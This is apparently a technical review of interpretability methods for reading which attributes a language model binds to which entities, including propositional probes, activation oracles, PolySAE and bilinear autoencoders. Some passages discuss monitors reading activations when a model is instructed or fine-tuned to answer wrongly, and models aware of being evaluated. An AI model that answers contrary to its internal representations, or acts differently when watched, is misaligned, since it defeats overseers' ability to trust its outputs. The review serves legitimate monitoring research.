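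The similarity scores themselves were less reliable. They didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, possibly because some of the 50 directions are unrelated to binding or because the directions miss part of the subspace. Feng and colleagues conclude that the method may be too noisy for texts with more than two people.

### How accurate the statements are

In the main evaluation, each text described two people and gave each a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The researchers built the probes using simple template sentences, then tested them on new texts from the same templates, on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from such texts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model directly about each person.

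The table shows the share of texts for which all six statements were right. The number in brackets is the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the output and the right answer combined. An output with one of six statements wrong scores 5/7, or 0.71.

| Texts | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.97 (0.99) |
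| Short stories | 0.93 (0.98) | 0.55 (0.90) |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 (0.78) | 0.26 (0.78) |
| Templates, misleading instruction | 0.07 (0.49) | 0.98 (0.99) |
| Short stories, misleading instruction | 0.04 (0.48) | 0.55 (0.90) |
| Spanish stories, misleading instruction | 0.06 (0.51) | 0.24 (0.76) |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.09 (0.68) |

These results depend on the binding subspace. When the researchers replaced it with a random subspace, the probes never got all six statements right, and the Jaccard index on the templates fell to 0.33. Probes that found every attribute but assigned them all to the same person would get the same score, since three of the six statements would be right and three wrong.

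Most errors on the stories probably come from finding the attributes rather than pairing them. The four probes found the right names, foods, countries and occupations in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the short stories. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed in about 68% of the stories, the most that any way of pairing the results could achieve. The actual figure of 55% would then mean the pairing was entirely right in about four out of five of those stories. The same calculation for the Spanish stories gives a limit of 35%, compared with an actual figure of 26%.

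### When the model's answers are wrong

The misleading instruction, "Always answer the opposite", was placed before the text. It ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. In a stronger test, shown in the last row of the table, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. The probes got worse but still recovered much of the information, while the model's answers contained none of it.

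In these tests, the activations still contained the right pairings when the output didn't. But a monitor could get the same statements more easily by giving these texts to another model. Probes would be more useful for pairings that the model infers but the text doesn't state. The tests also don't show that the model believes the statements, since the probes recover the text's claims about Alice whether or not they are true.

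A third test used texts that stated the genders and occupations of two people, sometimes contradicting gender stereotypes. Both the model's answers and the binding similarity were more accurate when the text matched the stereotype, but the binding similarity was much less biased. Feng and colleagues infer that gender bias affects both how the model binds attributes and how it later answers questions about them.

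Dai and colleagues ran this test again using their cells for entities and relations. They predicted the index of the right person from the activation at the word "male" or "female". Accuracy was 0.95 when the text matched the stereotype and 0.94 when the text contradicted it, both above the average accuracies that Feng and colleagues reported. The small difference suggests that stereotypes barely affect the part of the activation this method uses.

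A cell also contains a relation index, so this approach could distinguish where Alice was born from where she lives. It doesn't require each person to have the same set of facts. The fit stayed at about 0.95 across 13 text structures, including some in which the people had different relations. But the output is an index such as "second entity", which a reader still has to connect to a name, and fitting the method requires texts with labelled indices.

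Facts that change are another difficulty. If a text says that Alice lives in Paris and later that she moved to London, a method that assigns each city to a person could report that she lives in both. Reading only the final token doesn't solve this. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-70B could not reliably recover the contents of every box from that token after a series of changes. A monitor would have to collect facts from several positions and work out which still hold.

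### A readout that names the concepts but not their roles

The J-lens, a 2026 method, needs no list of names or countries. It gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that word. The lens can then list the words most strongly present in an activation. Its developers propose that these directions form a "workspace" for concepts the model can put into words.

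Such a list has the same weakness as a list of active latents. "Model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" could mean that the model plans to deceive the user or that the user plans to deceive the model. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the workspace contains anything that distinguishes such cases. They ran three Qwen and Gemma models with 12 to 27 billion parameters on sentences in which, for example, a doctor either treated someone or was treated. They varied the word order and grammar so that a person's place in the sentence didn't reveal their role.

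Linear probes on the full activations identified the roles almost perfectly. They did little better than chance on the part of each activation that the lens describes, and worse than they did on a random subspace of the same size. Removing the ten most active lens directions made only one of the three models, Gemma-3-27B, worse at telling who did what.

In two of the models, pushing activations along a direction fitted to separate the two roles changed which person the model named, but it didn't affect the underlying assignment of roles any more than control directions did. A monitor that relies on the workspace could therefore miss a role that the model represents elsewhere.

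### Asking questions about activations

A readout in full sentences could avoid this problem because a sentence has a subject and an object. In an approach called LatentQA, a language model receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. Early versions handled narrow tasks, such as explaining sparse autoencoder latents or reporting what a model believes about its user. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer a much wider range of questions.

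An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to accept activations as an extra kind of input. Researchers insert the activations at reserved places in its prompt and ask a question in ordinary language, such as "Where does Alice live?" The standard training combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of the words before or after a given stretch of activations.

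An oracle can state that Alice lives in Paris without having read that pairing from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the problem of text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text and answers from that. If the oracle receives the activations at every word of "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London", it can recover the words and infer from them who lives where. It would then give the right answer even if the model under study had lost or confused the pairing.

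The paper proposes several improvements, including better training conversations and activations from several layers and positions. Using more positions should help with binding, since the labels to be matched are at different words, but it also makes the text easier to reconstruct.

One way to rule out reconstruction is to ask about something the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues did this with fine-tuned models, whose activations encoded information that wasn't in the prompt. Their oracles' training data included no activations from fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that oracles can do more than recover text, but the method doesn't work for Alice's city, because the model gets that information only from the prompt.

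A better test would be to swap the binding IDs, as Feng and Steinhardt did. After the swap, the model gives Bob's city when asked for Alice's. An oracle that reads the pairing should do the same, while one that reconstructs the text from the names and cities should still answer "Paris", Alice's city in the original text. No one seems to have published this test.

An oracle can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the text. If a researcher asks it to choose between Paris and London, it will name one of them even if the activations favour neither. It may also favour whichever option comes last. To control for this, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) put the options in both orders when asking an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, then averaged the results. Questions about pairings need the same control.

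A missing answer also doesn't show that the information is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Naming the property in advance

These methods mostly find relations that someone already suspects. Contrastive covariance needs pairs of keys that differ in the chosen property, and propositional probes need a list of possible countries. An oracle needs no new training data for each property, but someone still has to think of the question. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this objection to propositional probes and describes them as far from an open-ended method that could reveal unexpected statements.

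By contrast, a sparse autoencoder can find concepts nobody listed, but it may not show which belong together. One could combine the two methods by replacing the probes for names and countries with the autoencoder's latents, then matching positions by binding similarity. The similarity should be computed from the original activations rather than the reconstructions, because the autoencoder may have left the binding IDs in the error term. A reader would still need to know what kind of relation connects two matched latents, and the similarity would have to become more reliable for texts with more than two people.

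## Sparse autoencoders with product terms

A standard sparse autoencoder can only add up the contributions of its latents. If a model stores something extra when two concepts occur together, the autoencoder must either use a separate latent for the combination or leave the extra part in the error term. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., ICML 2026) keeps the standard encoder but lets the decoder multiply latent values by each other.

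### The decoder

The code z comes from a linear map followed by ReLU and a TopK-style selection. The decoder then computes

x′ = c + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z ⊗ z is the list of all products of two latent values, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z is the list of all products of three. The matrix A is an ordinary dictionary with one column per latent, while B has a column for every pair and Γ has one for every triple. Training also sets the numbers λ₂ and λ₃. If both are zero, the model is a standard sparse autoencoder.

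A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. For a model with 768 entries per activation, storing a vector for each pair would take about 100 billion numbers. PolySAE avoids this by first projecting the code onto a shorter list, p = Uᵀz, and multiplying there:

x′ = c + C₁p + λ₂C₂(q ∗ q) + λ₃C₃(q ∗ q ∗ q)

The list q is the first r entries of p, and ∗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Since q is itself a sum over latents, multiplying it by itself produces every pair. If uᵢ is the first r entries of row i of U, the second-order term equals

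λ₂ Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼ C₂(uᵢ ∗ uⱼ)

So each pair still has its own vector, but the decoder calculates it from r numbers per latent instead of storing it.

With N latents and n entries per activation, a standard autoencoder has 2nN + n + N parameters. PolySAE adds n² + 2nr + 2. For GPT-2 Small, with n = 768 and r = 64, this adds 688,130 parameters to 25.2 million, an increase of 2.7%. Training took 108 minutes instead of 90.

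The drawback of this saving is that the vectors for all 134 million pairs lie in the space spanned by the 64 columns of C₂, so they have to share 64 dimensions. The products also don't encode order, because zᵢzⱼ = zⱼzᵢ. A duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck give the same product, unless the code has separate latents for the upper and the lower animal.

### Star, coffee and Starbucks

The paper's main example is the word "Starbucks", at which PolySAE's latents for "star" and "coffee" are both active. Suppose the activation there is

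v_star + v_coffee + v_brand

where the three vectors have length one and are perpendicular. A linear decoder that uses only the first two latents misses v_brand, for a squared error of 1. It could fix this with a third latent for brands or a single latent for Starbucks. PolySAE can instead make v_brand the vector for the product of "star" and "coffee". With both latents at 1, the reconstruction is exact, and the product disappears if either latent is inactive.

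Koromilas and colleagues argue that a linear decoder can't distinguish this composition from a mere co-occurrence of "star" and "coffee". But their decoder can't either if the two cases have the same code. Suppose a text describes a film star drinking coffee, and both latents are again at 1. The decoder adds v_brand here too, and the squared error of 1 now comes from adding a brand that isn't in the text. If both latents are at 0.5, the product is only 0.25 and the error falls to about 0.06. So the decoder can treat the two texts differently only to the extent that the encoder gives them different latent values.

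In the actual Starbucks passage, the paper contrasts these two latents with a standard autoencoder latent that is most active on "Apple" and "Google", which it counts as a failure to represent the composed meaning. But a latent for well-known companies seems a reasonable part of a description of Starbucks, and it supplies the same "brand" component that the product is supposed to add.

### Better single latents, similar reconstructions

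The researchers compared PolySAE with standard autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. They enforced sparsity in three ways for each model: TopK, BatchTopK (which applies the sparsity limit to a whole batch of activations) and Matryoshka (which also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one). All the autoencoders had 16,384 latents and a sparsity level of 64.

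The main measure was how well a single latent could classify texts. On each of six datasets, the researchers picked the latent whose average value differed most between two classes and fitted a classifier to it. The tasks included classifying biographies by profession, news stories by topic and product reviews by sentiment. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, averaged over the datasets and the three kinds of autoencoder.

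| Model | Standard | PolySAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The average gain is about 8 percentage points, and PolySAE did better in all twelve combinations of model and autoencoder. It did least well on Gemma, the largest model.

Part of PolySAE's gain comes from concentrating information in one latent rather than capturing more of it. The paper also reports how much the scores rose when the classifier could use five latents. Adding these increases to the single-latent scores reduces PolySAE's average lead to about 5.5 points. For the TopK autoencoders alone, the lead shrinks from 5.8 points to 0.8, and on Gemma the standard TopK autoencoder moves ahead by 7 points. A single clear latent is useful to someone reading a code, but these results don't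 suggest that the standard TopK codes lacked much of the information.

The Wasserstein distance between classes was also usually 2 to 10 times larger for PolySAE. This distance measures how far apart the classes are, as the average amount the latent values of one class must shift to match the distribution of the other. But doubling every latent value would also double the distance, so the comparison is only meaningful if both autoencoders' values are on the same scale.

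Reconstruction hardly changed with PolySAE. The mean squared error was higher in seven of the twelve combinations, lower in three and equal in two, and running the language model on the reconstructions gave nearly the same prediction loss. This is a little surprising, because PolySAE can do anything a standard autoencoder can, and one would expect its error to be lower if products of latents made up much of what standard autoencoders miss.

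That leaves the source of the better F1 scores unclear. PolySAE also requires the columns of U to be perpendicular and of equal length, which changes how the ordinary dictionary trains. On GPT-2 Small, this constraint alone raised the score from 75.0 to 77.9. The paper's ablations all keep the product terms, so they don't show how the same decoder would score with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero.

### What the learned products represent

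The product terms don't just record which latents often occur together, since common pairs don't have the largest vectors. Across pairs of latents in GPT-2 Small, the correlation between interaction strength and frequency of co-occurrence was 0.06, while the covariance of a standard autoencoder's latents had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence.

The first number rules out a simple explanation, but random interaction weights would also give a correlation near zero. The second number is high almost by construction, because two latents add to the average product in a covariance only where both are active.

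There is more direct evidence that some of the products are meaningful. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate how well passages in which both latents were active matched the concept expected from combining them. Of 70,000 pairs with noticeable interactions, 8,550 scored above 0.9 out of 1. It would help to know how often pairs with weak interactions score this well, since a passage that activates "genetic" and "modified" is probably about genetic modification regardless of the decoder's weights.

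The steering experiment doesn't test the product terms. For 27 concepts, the researchers added the ordinary dictionary vectors of two latents to GPT-2's activations, so any combining happened inside GPT-2. With PolySAE's vectors for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the standard autoencoder's vectors gave "Trans Mountain". PolySAE's vectors made the intended word more likely, by rank, in 71% of 324 cases, which is good evidence that its individual latents are useful for steering.

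### A second component for interactions

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, starts from the reconstruction error instead. Claflin hypothesizes that a model's activations encode both which features are present and how they combine, such as the difference between a surprise birthday and a surprise diagnosis. If so, a standard autoencoder's code should help predict what its reconstruction misses.

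The experiments used the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and an autoencoder with 50,000 latents. A second network, a neural factorisation machine, received the code and tried to predict the error x − x′. It had a linear part, Wz + b, and a part based on products of latents:

Σ zᵢzⱼ (vᵢ ∗ vⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Each vᵢ is a learned list of 300 numbers, and further layers turn the result into a prediction of the error. Claflin first trained this network on a finished autoencoder and then trained both together.

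The first version reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, and joint training reduced it by 41%. The autoencoder's errors changed the model's predictions about three times as much as random errors of the same size did, and the second network reduced that ratio to 2.1.

Most of this has little to do with interactions, however. In the first version, the linear part made up 95.5% of the correction and the products 4.5%. If the linear part receives the same code as the decoder, the two are equivalent to a single decoder:

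Dz + Wz = (D + W)z

A standard autoencoder could therefore make the same correction by learning better dictionary vectors. The first version's baseline also kept only the 250 largest latent values, and a linear correction could make up for some of what that removed. Claflin accepts that part of the improvement may come from combinations that a much larger autoencoder could learn.

In the joint version, the products added about one percentage point to what the linear part achieved alone. The linear part reduced the disturbance to the model's predictions by 50.9%, and the two together reduced it by 51.9%. The products looked more important on their own, reducing the disturbance by 8.6% with about 3% of the parameters.

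Claflin also used texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral to look for latents in the second network that respond to combinations of these attributes. Changing one such latent affected the probabilities of formal and emotional words in a way that wasn't just the sum of two separate effects (p = 0.027). Changing the linear weights had no such effect. This is a modest result for one latent, chosen from 7,500 because its activity varied most between the four kinds of text. It is also unclear what such latents represent, since the tokens that activated them most strongly were mostly punctuation marks and words like "that".

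### Latents that are active together

A simpler approach leaves the autoencoder unchanged and looks for groups of latents with similar patterns of activity. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did this with existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. They took the five most active latents at each token and connected latents in neighbouring layers if their values correlated above 0.9 across the prompt. After removing latents that were active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a module.

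Some modules corresponded to countries, and others to relations such as "capital city" or "language". When the researchers switched off the modules for China and "capital city" and amplified those for Nigeria and "language", a question about China's capital got the answer "English". Across ten countries and three relations, changing both country and relation worked in 90% of cases, or 75% when the researchers used only the most influential latent for each. For verb transformations such as antonyms and past tenses, the method worked in only 19% of cases. The researchers also had to choose the relevant modules by hand.

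These results involve no products, which matters for the other two methods. Researchers can amplify "Nigeria" and "language" separately, and the language model combines them into "English" by itself. So steering a model to a combined concept isn't evidence that a dictionary needs product terms.

Co-activation is less suited to finding out who lives where. The latents for "Alice" and "Paris" are active at different words, so their values don't rise and fall together. Even a latent that marks the first pair wouldn't connect them. Across just the two names and two cities, that latent is active at two words and the "Alice" latent at one, so their correlation is 0.58, well below the threshold of 0.9.

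### Why composing concepts isn't binding

According to the public summary of *PolySAE*, the method lets concepts "multiply and bind together", much as prefixes attach to words. Binding here means that two concepts form a third. The Alice and Bob problem is different, because both versions of the text contain the same concepts and only the pairing changes.

If "star" and "coffee" together always meant Starbucks, the two features alone would determine the compound, so it would add no binding information beyond features in Huang and colleagues' sense. An autoencoder could therefore represent every English compound perfectly and still contain no information about whether Alice lives in Paris or London.

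Suppose a single activation contains both facts, and the latents for Alice, Bob, Paris and London all have a value of 1 in either version of the text. All six products of two latents are then 1, including Alice with Paris and Alice with London. The decoder therefore receives the same code for both versions and produces the same output. If the two activations are m + δ and m − δ and are equally common, the decoder minimizes its average squared error by returning m, which gives an error of ‖δ‖² in each case. Adding more product terms cannot reduce this error, because they are computed from latents that have the same values in both versions.

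It may seem odd that products don't help, because multiplication is a classic solution to the binding problem. *PolySAE* cites the best-known version, Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations from 1990. As *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) explains, these multiply each filler by its own role and then add the results. With cities as fillers and people as roles, the text becomes

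v_Paris v_Aliceᵀ + v_London v_Bobᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by a vector whose inner product is 1 with v_Alice and 0 with v_Bob returns v_Paris, Alice's city. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as a principled solution to the binding problem. It works because it multiplies only the correct pairs. PolySAE adds the vectors before multiplying, so its products include both correct and incorrect pairs.

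This would be a problem even if the language model stored facts as products, which Wattenberg and Viégas consider as one possibility. The activation would contain vectors for Alice with Paris and Bob with London. PolySAE could have learned both vectors, but if it described the activation with separate latents for Alice, Bob, Paris and London, it would also add the vectors for Alice with London and Bob with Paris.

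Different latent values can make the products differ between correct and incorrect pairs. If Alice and Paris are at 1 and Bob and London at 0.5, the products are 1 and 0.25 for the two correct pairs and 0.5 for both incorrect pairs. But in this case the pairing is already clear from the four values, so the products aren't needed.

One of PolySAE's examples comes close to binding an attribute to an entity. Three latents interact at "Americans" in the phrase "Black Americans". One is most active on "black", "white" and "racial", another on "Americans", "Canadians" and "Australians", and the third on words such as "people". Judging by these words, "white Canadians" could activate the same three latents, so their product may mean something like "people described by race and nationality" without specifying which race or nationality.

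### How product terms could still help

Any benefit for binding has to come from changes in the code itself. Product terms might help by freeing up latents. If the decoder can build "Starbucks" from "star" and "coffee", the dictionary doesn't need a composed latent for it and could use the space for something like "belongs to the first person mentioned". However, "star" and "coffee" take up two of the 64 active places in the code instead of one, so weak binding information could be even more likely to miss the top 64.

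Training with products may also favour latents for roles. If a model stores "Paris, as the first person's city" as more than the sum of "Paris" and "first person", PolySAE could represent the extra part as a product. Training would then favour keeping a general latent for "first person", and the code would differ between the two versions of the text. But this only works if the model stores the combination this way. In the experiments on language models, binding IDs behaved like vectors added to the content of an activation, and a linear decoder can already reconstruct a sum.

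To test for either effect, researchers could train three autoencoders of the same size on the same activations: a standard one, PolySAE, and PolySAE with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero. They could then compare how well each one preserves the pairing of people with places in texts about two people and two places, by training probes on the codes and by checking the model's answers when it runs on the reconstructions.

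If PolySAE did better than the version without products, testing a larger standard autoencoder would help explain why. The larger autoencoder should catch up if PolySAE's advantage came from freeing space in the dictionary. If it didn't catch up, latents for roles would be a more likely explanation. Researchers could look for these latents directly by checking whether any single latent is active for the first person's city, whichever city that is.

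The small fact-retrieval model in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* would be a good first test because it needs little compute and a standard autoencoder recovered its entities and relations poorly. There is little reason to expect product terms to help, though, because the model's addresses are almost exactly sums, which leaves almost nothing for products to capture. The autoencoder also had enough latents, about five times as many as there were entities, relations and payloads. The test would be more informative if the model were trained to store two facts at the same position.

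Neither Koromilas and colleagues nor Claflin tested whether their methods match attributes to the right entity, and no later study appears to have done so. All six of PolySAE's classification tasks assign one label to a whole text, such as its topic or language. A code that mixed up the people mentioned in the text could still yield the right label.

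## Bilinear layers and quadratic readouts

PolySAE multiplies latent values after the encoder has computed them, so it can't restore a pairing that the code has lost. Multiplying entries of the activation itself avoids this problem, because two texts with the same code can still have different activations. Some models multiply activation entries in their own layers, and researchers can build the same operation into probes and autoencoders.

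### Bilinear layers

Many current language models replace the plain MLP with a gated linear unit. This multiplies the activation by two matrices, applies a nonlinear function to one of the results, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function:

g(x) = (Wx) ∗ (Vx)

Entry a of the output is a product of two weighted sums, (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x), where wₐ and vₐ are rows of W and V. This equals xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x. Any direction u in the output is a weighted sum of such entries, so its value has the same form:

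u·g(x) = xᵀBx, with B = Σₐ uₐ wₐvₐᵀ

The expression xᵀBx is a quadratic form. Because x appears on both sides, replacing B with the average of B and its transpose doesn't change its value, so we can always use a symmetric B.

If the activation is a sum of feature vectors fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, then

xᵀBx = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ fᵢᵀBfⱼ

The number fᵢᵀBfⱼ is the interaction strength of features i and j. Given the feature directions, a researcher can calculate it from the weights without running the model.

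As a small example, suppose the first entry of x is 1 at a negation such as "not". The second is 1 if the text seems to be leading up to a word like "bad", and −1 for a word like "good". If W has the single row (1, 0) and V the single row (0, 1), the layer outputs the product of the two entries. The symmetric B has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places, which gives these interaction strengths:

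| | Negation (1, 0) | "Bad" expected (0, 1) | "Good" expected (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| "Bad" expected | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| "Good" expected | −½ | 0 | 0 |

Each pair of different features occurs twice in the sum, so the output is 1 when negation and "bad" are both present and 0 when only one is.

A symmetric matrix also splits into perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length one, with eigenvalues λᵢ:

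xᵀBx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

This sum has no products of different eigenvectors, so a researcher can rank the eigenvectors by the absolute value of their eigenvalues and ignore those with small ones. In the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue ½ and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −½. Negation alone contributes ¼ through the first and −¼ through the second, and these cancel. When "bad" is also present, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0.

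### Eigenvectors in trained models

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this method to image classifiers and small language models. In a classifier for handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large enough to matter. The leading eigenvectors looked like parts of digits, such as the top stroke of a 5, and discarding all but a few eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

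For the language models, Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on both sides of a bilinear layer and used B to work out how its input latents combine into output latents. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, one output latent is active at words such as "not" and "never" and makes words like "good" and "safe" more likely. As in the example above, its strongest interactions are between latents for negation and latents that favour negative words, and neither kind has much effect by itself. This output latent's matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and the output calculated from their eigenvectors alone has a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's actual value.

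They chose this case by hand, but they also tested many other latents in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where the latent was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave most latents a correlation above 0.75.

These results depend on how long the autoencoder trains. In the largest model, 16 times as much training raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but lowered the normalised reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors can therefore differ greatly in how simply they describe a layer's interactions.

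Using bilinear layers worsened performance only slightly in these experiments. After the same number of passes over the training data, a small bilinear transformer had a loss of 1.337, and one with SwiGLU, a common gated linear unit, had a loss of 1.321. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while gradually removing the nonlinear function from its gated units. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned without this change, and the gap was still shrinking.

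### Matching two binding IDs

"Not" and "bad" have fixed directions, so a fixed pair of weight vectors can detect them. Binding IDs are harder because a model has to check whether two IDs match, whatever their values are.

Suppose an activation contains a person's ID, p = (p₁, p₂), and a city's ID, q = (q₁, q₂), in separate entries, so that x = (p₁, p₂, q₁, q₂). Both IDs have length one, and the city belongs to the person if they are equal. With two possible IDs, there are four cases:

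| Person's ID | City's ID | Same pair? | p·q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | No | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | No | 0 |

No linear readout can separate the matches from the mismatches. The two matching activations sum to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the two mismatching ones. Any weighted sum of the entries therefore has the same total over the matches as over the mismatches, so it can't be above a threshold for both matches and below it for both mismatches. The same argument works for any two different IDs. It also applies to a single latent of a standard sparse autoencoder, because the latent is active only when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold.

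The quadratic readout in the last column does separate them:

p·q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = xᵀBx

Here the entries of B that pair p₁ with q₁ or p₂ with q₂ are ½, and the rest are 0. The readout is 1 for every matching pair and less than 1 for every other pair, so it also works for IDs that never occurred in training, such as (0.6, 0.8). Similar IDs are still hard to tell apart. The readout for (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.96, close to the 1 that a matching pair gives. This difficulty fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a language model confuses people whose IDs are too similar.

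Several ordinary latents could do the same job for a short list of IDs. One could be active only when both IDs are (1, 0), and another only when both are (0, 1). But if IDs fill a continuous subspace, this would take many latents, whereas the quadratic readout needs only one matrix.

A quadratic readout still can't recover a pairing from an activation that doesn't encode it. If one activation adds up the IDs of both people and the IDs of both cities, then p and q are both (1, 1), and the readout is 2 regardless of who lives where. The readout needs either one pair per activation or two separate activations. With two activations, it becomes xᵢᵀMxⱼ, the form of both the query-key score and the binding similarity in propositional probes.

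*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) provides evidence that such products help in practice. It compares linear probes on Pythia models with probes that add a single product of two weighted sums. On a task about agreement between tokens, adding the product raised the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one by 16.8 to 20 percentage points.

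One product can compare only one-dimensional labels, such as +1 and −1, so the two-dimensional IDs above need two. But a few products might be enough for an attention head, since the order subspaces that Lee, Belinkov and colleagues found in Llama usually had two or three dimensions. Using few products also limits how much a probe can learn by itself. For an activation with 4,096 entries, an unrestricted quadratic probe has about 8.4 million coefficients, while a linear probe with one added product has about 12,000.

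The vision transformer DINOv2-Large also seems to use a quadratic form to store which patches belong together. Li and colleagues found that comparing two patches' activations directly worked better than first assigning each patch to a discrete object and comparing the assignments. Reducing activations to a list of active latents before comparing them might similarly lose information.

### Bilinear autoencoders

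Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, built quadratic readouts into the autoencoder itself. Each latent has a matrix Bᵢ, and its value is

zᵢ = xᵀBᵢx

The decoder doesn't reconstruct x. It reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of all products of two entries, as a weighted sum of the matrices:

xxᵀ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢBᵢ

For an activation with 1,024 entries, this table has about a million numbers. Training never has to write it out, because the squared error expands to

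‖x‖⁴ − 2‖z‖² + zᵀKz

where K contains the inner products between the latents' matrices. The sparsity penalty depends only on the relative sizes of a latent's values across many tokens, so unlike the L1 penalty, it doesn't push all the values down.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, a follow-up by Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), compares three kinds of latent. An atomic latent squares a single weighted sum, (w·x)². A composite latent is a weighted sum of a few such squares, and a general quadratic latent can use any number of them. Composite latents are useful for concepts that occupy a curve or a region instead of a single direction. For example, one composite latent with two directions can capture a circle, which a standard autoencoder needs several latents to cover.

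Across the layers tested in a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, composite latents reconstructed the products better than atomic ones, and general quadratic latents did best. In the layer examined more closely, five directions captured most of a typical composite latent, while most general quadratic latents used nearly all the available dimensions, which makes them much harder to interpret. The earlier paper reports that about half of roughly 50 candidate groups of latents showed nonlinear structure, such as a circle for the first digits of years. The candidates were chosen because their latents interacted strongly, so the share among all latents could be lower.

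Some latents also distinguish between uses of the same word. One has opposite signs at "in" depending on whether a time or a place comes next. This is closer to recording the word's role than a latent that only detects the word, but a standard autoencoder could make the same distinction with two latents.

Neither paper tested whether bilinear autoencoders preserve pairings. The table xxᵀ determines the activation x except for its overall sign. But a weak binding ID may be even less likely to get its own latent than in a standard autoencoder. Suppose the ID is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and a tenth as long. A standard latent for the ID can recover about 1% of the squared length of x. An atomic latent for the ID alone can recover only about 0.01% of the squared size of the table, because the ID's own part of the table scales with the square of its length. Most of the ID's effect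 on the table, about 2% of the squared size, is in products of the ID with other content. Capturing these products takes latents that combine the two, such as "Paris" with "first pair", so the dictionary could again need an entry for every combination.

An atomic latent also has the same value for an ID and its opposite, so it couldn't distinguish two people marked with d and −d. A composite latent could distinguish them by combining the ID with a feature whose sign is known.

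Individual latents are unstable too. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the sparsity penalty, 15% to 50% of the latents agreed between autoencoders, although the overall subspaces were more than 90% similar at comparable levels of sparsity. They leave to future work whether changing these latents affects the model's output.

### Order, numbers of pairs and ordinary models

A symmetric matrix, like PolySAE's products, doesn't distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck unless the activation marks their roles. The matrix in a query-key score doesn't have to be symmetric, because the query and the key come from different activations.

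The number of interactions also grows with the square of the number of latents, as in query-key attribution. A dictionary of 34 million latents has about 580 trillion pairs for every output latent. Only pairs of active latents matter on any one input, but a researcher has to consider the rest to know what a layer does on all inputs. Several layers together are harder still to analyze, because each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) notes that writing out all the coefficients of a deep bilinear network can be impractical, and proposes working with the layers' smaller tensors instead.

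Most deployed models don't have purely bilinear layers, so researchers can't read their weights exactly in this way, but they can still train quadratic probes on the models' activations. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), for example, uses polynomial classifiers to detect harmful requests. But such a probe doesn't show how the model's layers combine the information.

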